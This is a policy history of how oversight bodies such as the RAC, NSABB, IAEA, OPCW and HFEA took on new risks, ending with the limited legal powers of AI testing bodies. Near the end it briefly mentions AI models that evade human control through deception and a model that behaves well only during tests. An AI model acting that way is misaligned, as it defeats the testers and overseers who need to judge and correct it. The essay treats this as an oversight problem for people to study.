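In the summer of 1982, two members of the RAC, Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School and the molecular biologist Richard Novick, proposed amending the NIH Guidelines to prohibit "the construction of biological weapons by molecular cloning". According to Piller's *Decoding Biotechnology* (1985), the rest of the committee rejected the proposal after a heated debate, on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention was already broad enough to cover such work. Piller was a journalist and a critic of the Pentagon's biological research, but he reports the majority's reason accurately.

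That reason was partly sound, since the convention bans biological weapons however a country makes them, but the convention binds only governments. Piller pointed out that it had no means of checking whether they complied, and that no American law stopped companies or universities from developing such weapons. Congress did not pass such a law until 1990. Until then, the amendment would have covered university laboratories with NIH grants, where the committee had the most influence.

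It would have done less about the armed forces. *Watch on human experiments* (1984) reported that all government agencies had voluntarily agreed to follow the committee's procedures. Compliance was patchy, however. According to Piller, an institute working for the Army did gene-splicing research on nerve gas antidotes throughout 1982 but did not register a local biosafety committee until October 1983.

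The RAC would also have struggled to recognise weapons work. The convention allows research on defences such as vaccines, and Piller notes that even the military accepted that defensive and offensive research differ only in how people apply the results. To enforce a ban, the committee would have had to judge a laboratory's purpose, and it had little information. William Gartland, who ran the NIH office that supported the RAC, said in 1983 that his office had never given the committee the Defense Department's annual reports on chemical and biological research, although these were public. Goldstein, who had left the RAC by then, asked how its members could decide intelligently "if they don't know what's going on".

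Two later cases show how the committee handled experiments that might produce weapons when it had no rule about them. In October 1982 it approved a Harvard proposal to clone the gene for diphtheria toxin. Piller read the minutes and found that members had discussed only whether the scientists could do the work safely. In February 1984 the committee considered a Defense Department plan to clone the gene for Shiga toxin, which causes a form of dysentery, in order to make a vaccine. Paul Warnke, a former head of the US arms control agency, was among those who objected that the experiment could produce a weapon and undermine the convention. The committee approved the plan, but Gartland's office rejected the approval because several members had voted against it.

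Piller took the Shiga case as further proof that the RAC could not oversee the military. But the case also seems to count in the committee's favour, because by 1984 some members were willing to vote against an experiment that outsiders had called a weapons risk, and their dissent stopped it. Still, the committee was much keener to extend its remit to patients. Early in 1984 it voted overwhelmingly to require full-committee clearance for any plan to put recombinant DNA into people.

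Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), doubted that the RAC could have dealt with weapons. He argued that nobody could expect policy judgements from a committee "constituted on narrow technical grounds around safety". He also thought its members wanted to advance the technology and so preferred not to discuss its use in war. NIH could have addressed the first criticism by appointing arms control experts, much as it had appointed ethicists, but they would not have helped if most members did not want to hear from them.

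### The Fink report and a separate board

The treaty argument looked much weaker after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, and a treaty between governments offers little protection against one person acting alone. Ordinary research was also causing concern. Earlier that year, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated animals.

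The National Academies asked a committee led by Gerald Fink, an MIT geneticist, to consider what scientists should do. The committee finished its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (National Research Council, 2004), in late 2003. The Fink report, as it is usually known, warned that the technologies behind new medicines could also help people create "the next generation of biological weapons".

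Fink's committee proposed relying on scientists' voluntary self-governance and on what the National Academies called "expansion of an existing regulatory process", namely the system for reviewing recombinant DNA. Local biosafety committees would watch for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread, and would refer difficult cases to an enlarged RAC. Journal editors would provide another check before publication.

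The proposed board, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), would instead advise on the whole system, keep the list of worrying experiments up to date and bring together biologists and people from the security services, who rarely talked to one another. The RAC was a poor place for those conversations. It met in public, where discussing whether a finding was too dangerous to publish might reveal the finding, and its members had been chosen for their knowledge of genetics, medicine and ethics.

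The government created the board in 2004 and gave it to the same NIH office that supported the RAC. But the government never asked the RAC, the national body in the old system, to review the seven kinds of experiment. The system's local biosafety committees got a share of the work only after the government issued policies on dual-use research in 2012 and 2014. The 2014 policy required universities to have an "institutional review entity" for such projects, and a university could use its existing biosafety committee.

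On paper, the NSABB had the expertise that the RAC lacked. Its charter, on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, allows up to 25 voting members and suggests areas of expertise such as intelligence, law enforcement, export controls and scientific publishing. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence send non-voting representatives, and the board can hold closed meetings. But it can only advise, and it takes up issues when the government asks. It is also a very small operation. The 2024 charter estimates the annual cost at about $147,000 plus a fifth of one employee's time, less than half of what NIH spent on NExTRAC.

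### Two papers about bird flu

The board's hardest test came in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin both found that a few genetic changes could let a virus of this type spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use because flu affects them much as it affects people.

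The finding mattered for public health, since some experts had doubted that H5N1 could cause a human pandemic. But publishing the full methods might help someone start one. Biosafety reviewers had checked the laboratories and NIH had approved the grants, yet nobody had decided in advance whether the results should be published. The NSABB saw the papers only after the teams had submitted them to *Science* and *Nature*.

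In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It had never made such a request before. The next month flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year.

In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after some further changes. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets which caught his virus through the air did not die, so it seemed less dangerous than many people had assumed. Health officials also argued that the details would help them recognise threatening mutations in wild viruses.

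The board had hoped that the government could send the full papers only to scientists and officials who needed them, but the government had no workable legal way to do this. Officials could classify research or leave it open, with few options in between. One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that the agenda for the March meeting had favoured publication from the start.

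Some of this was good practice, because a board should change its advice when it gets better evidence. But the NSABB could do very little even with the right experts. It became involved too late to stop the experiments, and no agency could carry out the compromise it preferred. The same month, the White House tried to address the timing problem by telling agencies to look for dual-use problems in the research they were funding, although only in work on listed pathogens and toxins.

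### Dismissals and a funding pause

NIH's list of the board's meetings shows none between November 2012 and October 2014. In July 2014, NIH dismissed 11 of the 23 members by email. Many had served since the board's first year and had voted on the bird flu papers. NIH described the change as a normal rotation to bring in new expertise, and the members had served long terms. But it removed nearly half the board and much of its experience at once, shortly before the subject became urgent again.

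In the summer of 2014, staff at government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus. That October, the White House paused federal funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service (2025) traces the pause to these accidents as well as to the H5N1 debate, although the accidents had nothing to do with Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments. The pause initially affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions.

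In 2004 the government worried mainly that terrorists might use published research. By 2014 it also worried that a single leak of an altered virus might start a pandemic. The White House asked the NSABB to recommend how to judge research on such viruses. Nobody asked the RAC to take part in the reassessment, although it had been set up to prevent accidents such as leaks.

The board's advice had some influence on policy. At a meeting in May 2016, it recommended special review for only a small part of gain-of-function research. NSABB (2016), the summary of that meeting, records NIH's deputy director Lawrence Tabak crediting the board's work since 2004 with "tangible changes in U.S. policy". The framework the White House issued in January 2017 largely followed the board's approach. Before an agency could fund a project likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, a departmental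 panel would weigh its risks and benefits.

The 2017 framework ended the pause, but the panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the next five years. The definition was narrow, and the panel met in private, which was one of Edward Hammond's complaints when NIH closed the RAC. Covid-19 then set off a bitter argument over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received some American money. Officials asked the NSABB to look again at the rules on dangerous pathogens and dual-use research. The board's chair, Gerald Parker, told members that they should help federal oversight keep up with rapid advances in science (NSABB, 2022).

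The board was asked, among other things, whether a list of pathogens and experiments could address future threats. It published its proposals in March 2023, and a new federal policy followed in May 2024. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the new policy replaced the dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014 and the pandemic framework of 2017 with a single set of rules.

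In testimony to a Senate committee that July, Wolinetz (2024) rejected the idea that American biosecurity rules had not changed. She listed two decades of reviews by Congress, outside experts and advisory committees including the NSABB, and said the framework had been through repeated "re-examination and revision". Her point is fair, since the government rewrote the rules several times, but it was much slower to give anyone the power to enforce them beyond federally funded research.

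### From a list of pathogens to a test of consequences

The 2024 policy hardly had a chance to work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for the policy. Over the following weeks, NIH told grant holders to identify work that might fall under the order. The replacement is the U.S. Government policy of 20 July 2026.

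Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, identifies the main change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. A scientist working with any biological agent now has to ask whether the work could produce one of the policy's seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that resists treatment, and whether it could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. Research that aims at such a result, achieves it or carries a substantial risk of it cannot receive federal funding.

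Research that only might have such a result falls into a middle category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Relevant experts must consider the likelihood non-trivial, so the category excludes research where the result is technically possible but highly unlikely. Scientists can still get funding for this work, but only after a new review board has considered it, and they must show how changes to the experiment will keep it from becoming the prohibited kind.

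A test based on consequences can cover organisms that nobody has thought to list. The policy specifically includes mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The test applies whether the harm would come from a leak or an attack, and the policy counts the spread of dangerous information as a possible harm. Most of the seven outcomes have close counterparts in the Fink report. Officials have therefore had a reasonable description of the danger since 2004, while the pathogen list went out of date.

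The drawback is that people will disagree more about consequences than about whether a virus is on a list. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who favour tighter rules feared that vague wording would make it harder to tell what the government would fund, although a U.S. Government summary promises "a single, clear standard". Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported that infectious disease experts were also concerned that limits on carefully regulated research could leave countries less ready for the next outbreak. The policy allows work on vaccines and other countermeasures, but scientists cannot always tell in advance which experiments will contribute to one.

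Universities will do most of the work of identifying which projects meet the definitions. The lead scientist on every grant application must state in writing whether the project meets either one, and a university official must certify the application. A university whose research might meet a definition needs a review entity of at least five people with relevant scientific knowledge. The policy encourages, but does not require, including members of the local biosafety committee. If a project unexpectedly turns into the prohibited kind, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The penalties are heavier than any that backed the RAC. For a violation, a university can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

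The government still has limited control over research it does not fund. A university that takes federal life sciences money must look for dangerous work funded by others and report it every year. An institution without this funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them could count against it if it later applies for funds or contracts.

### The missing review board

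The policy ordered federal agencies to set up a single Independent Third-Party Review Board within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. Its members must include specialists in biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement, national security and ethics, and intelligence agencies will be able to give it information. The board must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It should normally finish a review within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.

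The board's expertise and access to secrets are close to what the RAC's critics wanted in the 1980s, but it has less power than its name suggests. It makes recommendations, and the agency that wants to fund the research decides. The board can also check up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not dangerous. These checks might prove more useful than its advice, because a dishonest or careless scientist would otherwise never come to its attention.

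The October deadline appears to have passed without any public announcement that the board exists. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that scientists or officials flagged in 2025 stay paused until the board and the agencies' detailed instructions are in place. The delay therefore holds up researchers, some of whose work may turn out to be harmless. Officials can take their time, because a pause is much less damaging to them than approving a project that goes wrong.

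The NSABB seems to have become inactive. Its most recent known charter dates from April 2024 and was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. In September 2026, NIH's page for the board showed no newer charter, five voting members for 25 seats, and no meeting since November 2024. Congress requires the board by law, so officials cannot abolish it as simply as they closed NExTRAC. But they can leave its seats empty and give it no work, which may be what has happened.

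The board's last assignment from officials, and its most forward-looking, was to work out how to prevent the misuse of biological AI models, including how to measure both a model's ability and its "propensity" to help with dangerous tasks. The July policy leaves monitoring of that field to its interagency group on AI and biology. The group may have better access to secret information than the NSABB did, but it does not have to meet in public or publish what it finds.

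Some members of Congress want a stronger body established by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* includes independent federal review and an outright ban among its options. The Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, to review federal funding before scientists receive it. A 2025 House version would let a majority of the board's members add categories of research to its remit by publishing them in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. No earlier American body in this field could widen its own remit this way. But the board would review only federally funded work, leaving out privately funded laboratories.

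### Could the RAC have done it?

This history has two plausible explanations. A committee built to prevent accidents may have been unable to learn to deal with misuse, or it could have learned but nobody gave it the authority to do so.

The diphtheria toxin case is the best evidence that the RAC was unsuited to judging the risk of deliberate misuse. Its members could have asked how someone might misuse the gene, and Goldstein and Novick had forced them to debate weapons only months earlier, yet they discussed only safety. The RAC also met in public, which had helped people trust gene therapy but was the wrong setting for deciding which details to keep secret. If NIH had closed the meetings and brought in intelligence officers, it would effectively have created a new committee.

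However, before the RAC reviewed gene therapy, NIH had successfully changed the committee's membership and given a subcommittee time to write new questions. NIH made no comparable effort on weapons and did not even forward the Defense Department's public reports. After the anthrax attacks, the Fink committee examined the existing system and thought the government could build on it. The government chose not to, so the idea was never tested.

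For the years after 2004, lack of power is the more convincing explanation, because the NSABB ran into the same limits as the RAC even though it was a new body, designed for misuse, with experts the RAC never had. It could not stop an experiment or restrict a paper, it depended on officials for its assignments, and NIH could remove half its members in a day. Enlarging the RAC and giving it those powers might have worked better than creating a specialist board without them.

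But lack of power does not explain the 1982 vote. Goldstein and Novick proposed a small extension that the RAC could have recommended to NIH's director, and their colleagues on the committee rejected it. Some may have believed the treaty was enough, and others may have wanted to keep an awkward subject away from a promising technology.

NIH's files from 2003 to 2005 could help settle the question, because they may explain why officials did not enlarge the RAC. If officials concluded that its members could not handle secret information or judge security threats, that would support the view that the committee could not adapt. If they mainly wanted to spare researchers another layer of review, the RAC's abilities had little to do with the decision.

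The July policy may also provide a fairer test than past cases do. Some universities will probably base their review entities on their biosafety committees, and others will recruit new people with security experience, but all will work under the same rules and penalties. If the new federal board checks a random sample of the projects that each group passed as harmless, it can compare how many dangerous ones they missed. More mistakes by the biosafety committees would suggest that the habits of a body built for accidents are hard to change. Similar results would suggest that such bodies can learn the work once they have the job and the authority. The comparison would have to account for large universities having more staff and riskier research. The board would also have to publish its results, which the policy does not require.

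## Bodies that did take on a new kind of risk

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) and the NSABB both struggled with deliberate misuse. But oversight of American biology may be a poor guide to oversight bodies in general, because most of its rules depended on research grants rather than on a law or a treaty. Two international agencies and a British fertility regulator, all with a firmer legal basis, have taken on problems outside their original work, and so has a British advisory committee with almost no legal basis.

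### Nuclear inspectors and Iraq's hidden programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges these countries to accept inspections, and in 1971 the agency's board approved a standard inspection agreement. Under this agreement, a government declared its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors checked this declaration by measuring the stocks at agreed points inside the declared buildings.

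The agency also had a formal duty to make sure that nothing was missing from the declaration, but it hardly looked for omissions. According to *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011), a paper from VERTIC, a British research centre on verification, experts assumed that a secret programme would be exposed because it would draw on declared material or facilities.

Iraq had not declared all its nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights in the country, and they found a large nuclear weapons programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA already inspected. Iraq had declared three facilities there, but its scientists had separated plutonium and enriched uranium in other buildings on the site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter.

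Iraq had broken its agreement, but the agreement also left much room for concealment, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written largely at an American national laboratory. A country did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, so Iraq could nearly finish several large plants before it had to tell the agency about them. Countries never had to declare factories that made parts for enrichment machines, because those factories handled no nuclear material. Iraq also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate that was not yet pure enough to fall under the reporting rules.

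The agency could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but governments had come to see such a demand as a confrontation that needed compelling evidence. At least one government suspected a site called Tarmiya before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up on this suspicion even if it had known about it.

The danger still came from a government that wanted a bomb, but finding a concealed programme takes different skills from auditing a declared one. The agency began to wipe surfaces and analyse the particles, and to use intelligence from its member states. It also needed staff who understood centrifuges and weapon design.

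The International Atomic Energy Agency learned quickly. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but the agency's samples indicated several batches. When officials showed the board American satellite pictures of two apparent waste stores, the governors were, in Rosenthal and colleagues' phrase, "stunned to silence". North Korea refused to let inspectors into the stores, and the board reported the country to the Security Council, which could not make it comply. In South Africa, the government let inspectors go wherever they needed to. Their questions about a shaft in the Kalahari Desert helped persuade it to disclose in 1993 that it had built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons. The inspectors used much the same methods in both countries, and the outcomes differed because only South Africa gave them the access they needed.

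### A protocol that countries can decline

The agency's members then had to decide whether it needed new legal powers. In the second volume of the history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) describe two readings of the existing agreements. The generous reading was that a duty to look for undeclared material implied the powers needed to do so, and Spain argued for something close to this. The strict reading, which Egypt preferred, was that the agency had only the powers spelled out in the text. The agency's officials advised caution. Each agreement was a contract with a particular country, so the agency could not decide its meaning alone.

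The International Atomic Energy Agency made some changes under its existing powers, including earlier reporting of new plants from 1992 and, from 1995, particle sampling wherever inspectors already had access. The rest went into a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in May 1997.

A country that accepts the protocol has to describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including relevant research and factories that handle no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site. They can also ask to visit other places when the country's information is inconsistent.

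To limit the cost to industry, the negotiators left dual-use equipment and equipment for building the weapon itself off the protocol's reporting lists. They also dropped the agency's earlier proposal to verify some imports. The five recognised nuclear powers chose which measures to accept. The United States accepted them all, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with countries without nuclear weapons.

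The biggest gap results from the decision to ask countries for new consent. VERTIC's paper argues that the protocol only fills in duties countries already have, so they should not be able to refuse it, but governments have not accepted this. A treaty conference in 2010 called joining the protocol "the sovereign decision of any state", and the agency's members used the same words in a 2021 resolution quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. Associated Press' *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections* reported that Egypt objected to accepting more inspections while Israel remained outside the treaty. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), many South American governments have hesitated over new commitments, citing how little progress the nuclear powers have made on their own disarmament.

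Most countries did sign the protocol. In June 2026 the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) counted 140 countries with both the standard agreement and the protocol in force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* found that 47 had only the standard agreement at the end of 2024. Many of those have little nuclear industry to inspect. After a country signs, the agency still has to evaluate whether all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. A 2026 statement from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reported that the agency had concluded that it did in 75 countries and was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol.

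Some of the countries that most needed watching stayed out. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) listed five countries that the agency had caught since 1997 failing to declare past nuclear activities: Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea and Syria. In 2011, VERTIC named Egypt and Syria among the governments that said they did not intend to join. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it for a time, then stopped.

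Iran has also kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Liechtenstein (2026) reported in November, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, that the agency could not verify what had happened to the country's near-weapons-grade uranium. One enrichment plant at Isfahan has never been inspected, because the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to visit. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling". Iran says it cannot discuss inspections under threat of further attack. The dispute over these sites is about basic access, which Iran already owed under the standard agreement before the protocol existed.

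### Novichok and the list of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has carried out the convention since it came into force in 1997, and keeps lists of chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. The strictest list, Schedule 1, is for chemicals with few uses except as weapons. Novichoks, a group of nerve agents, were not on it, although the Soviet Union had developed them during the Cold War, as the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* recounts.

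In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure, in nearby Amesbury that June, killed a woman who had no connection to him. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed that the chemical was not on any of its lists.

The convention has a shortened procedure for technical changes of this sort, so its members did not have to negotiate a new treaty. Any member can propose a change. The OPCW's director-general evaluates it, and a council of 41 countries makes a recommendation, which takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. If one does, the proposal goes to a conference of all the members.

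In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. The council agreed in January 2019, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision. The Arms Control Association quoted Russia's mission in The Hague as calling the proposal politically motivated. Russia had put forward its own list. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that a country then objected to the Western proposal, and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records an objection to Russia's list. After several rounds of talks, Russia submitted a modified version, and the conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019. Chemistry World noted that these were the first additions since the convention came into force. They took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research's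 *CWC Schedule 1 amendment*.

The procedure worked even though Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, was a party to the deal. But the task was fairly easy, because using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal and the OPCW's chemists already knew how to analyse nerve agents. The amendment added duties to declare the chemicals and accept inspections, which do little to stop a government from hiding a small stock for assassinations.

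The amendment also left related chemicals off the list. In August 2020, ten weeks after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that his samples contained a nerve agent similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the list, even though the drafters had defined whole families of compounds rather than naming single ones.

The OPCW's members had made a more important change in June 2018. Until then, its inspectors could normally establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not say who. A special conference told them to identify those responsible where the evidence allowed, which is closer to detective work than to checking declared stocks. Members found it much harder to agree on this power to accuse governments than on a list of chemicals. Several countries opposed it, so supporters had to force a vote in an organisation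 that prefers consensus. CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on the meetings, said the vote had "a political cost", and the dispute carried over into the next budget.

### Embryo research and votes in Parliament

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began as a regulator of fertility treatment. The birth of the first test-tube baby in 1978 had raised the question of what to do with spare embryos, and a 1990 Act required clinics and researchers to get a licence from the new authority. Researchers could study embryos only for a few purposes, such as understanding infertility, miscarriage or serious genetic disease, and for no more than 14 days.

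Later in the 1990s biologists learned to grow stem cells from human embryos. These cells can turn into many kinds of tissue, and researchers hoped to use them to treat diseases such as Parkinson's. None of the Act's purposes covered this research. According to Spiked's opinion article *Embryo research let it grow* (2000), the HFEA and a government commission on genetics jointly asked for a change in the law in 1998. The article blamed the delay that followed on public nervousness about BSE and genetically modified food.

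The 1990 Act let ministers add new research purposes by regulation, without a new Act, if both Houses approved. Michael Fabricant, a Conservative MP who supported the change, asked why such a serious matter did not need a full bill. Hansard records the health minister Yvette Cooper's reply that Parliament had considered the question in detail in 1990 and created the power on purpose. MPs had already debated the subject for ten hours.

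The Commons approved the regulations by 366 votes to 174 in a free vote, in which parties do not instruct their members, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK parliament approves embryo stem cell research*. The Lords approved them in January 2001. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* (UK Government, 2001) let the HFEA license research into how embryos develop and into serious disease and its treatment. The 14-day limit stayed in place. The HFEA was already familiar with embryo research. Patients had donated some 48,000 embryos to research between 1991 and 1998, according to Hansard (2000).

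The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and within months this proved to be a weakness. In November 2001 an anti-abortion group persuaded a court that embryos made by cloning were therefore outside the law. Parliament hurriedly banned reproductive cloning. Higher courts later ruled that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along, because Parliament had plainly meant to regulate embryos however scientists made them. The NIH Guidelines also had a definition tied to one technique, but no judge could fix the problem.

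Human-animal embryos were the next difficulty. Human eggs are scarce, so some researchers wanted to put human DNA into cow eggs with the nucleus removed. The HFEA decided in 2007 that it could license this work. MPs then rejected a ban by 336 votes to 176, and Parliament confirmed and defined the HFEA's powers in a new Act in 2008.

The same Act created another power to make regulations, for treatments that prevent mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which a child gets from its mother. In mitochondrial donation, doctors replace the mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, so the child inherits DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass on the donor's DNA. Both Houses approved the treatment in February 2015, the Commons by 382 votes to 128. Clinics need a special licence, and the HFEA must also approve each patient.

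This extension came closer than the HFEA's others to a new class of risk, because an error could affect people several generations later. Even so, the HFEA mainly needed embryologists and geneticists, whom it already knew.

Parliament's method is slow to cover things that Parliament has not named. Scientists can now use stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that resemble early embryos. Most lawyers think the Act does not cover these structures, and researchers drew up a voluntary code for them in 2024.

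### Dangerous pathogens and prions

The UK's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens dates from 1981, three years after a photographer at Birmingham University died of smallpox that had escaped from a laboratory. It advises ministers and the workplace safety regulator on the risks of infection. The government widened its remit in 1991, and the remit now includes assessing the risk from BSE and related diseases.

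BSE, or mad cow disease, appeared in British cattle in the 1980s. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beref. The cause of both diseases is a prion, a protein that spreads by making other proteins misfold. Much of what specialists in viruses or bacteria know does not apply to prions, because prions have no genes, can survive ordinary sterilisation and may take years to make anyone ill.

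In 1990 the government set up a separate body, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, for BSE, which was a stranger risk than the germs the government's existing committee covered. The older committee helped with advice on protecting laboratory and hospital staff, which was close to its usual work. It took over the broader task only after the government closed the specialist committee in 2011, when the epidemic was long past its peak.

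The case is therefore better described as the creation of a new body that later handed over its work. Specialists did the early work, when nobody knew how many people would die, and a general committee took over once scientists understood the subject much better. The committee, which has a chair and up to 17 members, also has a limited role. It advises officials when they ask and cannot order a hospital or a slaughterhouse to do anything.

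### What the four have in common

| Body | Statute or treaty? | Built-in amendment procedure? | Triggering shock | Did the old expertise fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Treaty, plus an agreement with each country | None that could widen access without each country's consent | Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Partly; it needed intelligence, sampling and weapons specialists |
| HFEA | Statute | Yes, regulations approved by both Houses, for some changes | None; scientists wanted to do new research | Mostly |
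| OPCW (Novichok listing) | Treaty | Yes, for changes to the lists | Salisbury poisoning, 2018 | Yes |
| Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens | Neither; ministers set its terms | None needed | BSE epidemic | Partly; laboratory safety carried over, but prions needed other specialists |

The HFEA and the OPCW already had procedures for extending their remits, and both used them for things close to their existing work. The people who wrote the procedures expected them to be used that way, to add a purpose to a list of purposes or a chemical to a list of chemicals. The two cases are good evidence that such a procedure can keep a remit up to date, but much weaker evidence that it can bring in a new class of risk.

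The IAEA had to change more than either of them, and it did so without a clause of this kind. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the protocol's success to American leadership, a persistent director general, and the nuclear powers' willingness to accept some of the measures themselves. It also helped that Iraq had just lost a war and so could not obstruct the talks. A government designing a new oversight body cannot arrange most of these conditions in advance.

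An easy procedure for widening a body's remit is also not enough, because someone has to want to use it. The HFEA asked for its wider remit. NIH could easily have amended its guidelines to add weapons to the RAC's remit, but the RAC's members voted against it.

The HFEA also had the advantage that stem cell research on embryos was illegal until Parliament allowed it, so scientists who wanted to do the research had a strong incentive to press for a wider remit for the authority. When an activity is legal until someone regulates it, the people who profit from it gain from delay. This was true of privately funded recombinant DNA work in the United States, and it is true of most AI development.

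These four cases are a very small sample, and they were found by searching for bodies that had adapted, so they show that a body can extend its work to a new risk but not how often this happens. A fair test would list bodies that faced a new danger, including those that did nothing and left little trace, and count how many responded. In most of the four cases, the change also followed harm or a discovery. People had died in Amesbury and from BSE, and Iraq's programme came to light only because the country had lost a war. Waiting for such an event would be a poor plan for a danger whose first serious case might be irreversible.

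Vermeer concludes that none of the historical models he examined perfectly fits AI. He thinks an international structure like the nuclear one might suit AI if the dangerous systems need large resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. A data centre full of advanced processors might meet that condition. But the IAEA caught North Korea in a false declaration because plutonium leaves particles behind, and investigators have no equally reliable trace to look for in an AI model that behaves well only during tests.

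## The remits and legal powers of AI testing bodies

The American and British bodies that test AI models have no treaty or statute behind them. Governments created them by announcement, and companies give them access to models voluntarily. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the chemical weapons inspectors and Britain's fertility regulator each had a treaty or statute to rely on when they took on new work. Any proposal for the AI testing bodies to oversee loss of control has to explain how they would gain access to an unwilling company's systems, and what would protect them if they reported something unwelcome.

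In 2026 the US government gained some power over which AI models companies release, but most of it went to agencies other than the testing centre. The European Union and three American states impose the firmest legal duties concerning loss of control.

### One American centre, three names

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main policy on AI. The order treated a model as needing oversight if it might make weapons of mass destruction much easier for non-experts to build, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. American policy therefore covered loss of control from the institute's start. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but the institute itself had no power to demand anything.

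President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the change as a reform that would keep the centre inside NIST. The new list of tasks, reproduced in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as areas of risk, but not AI systems that evade human control.

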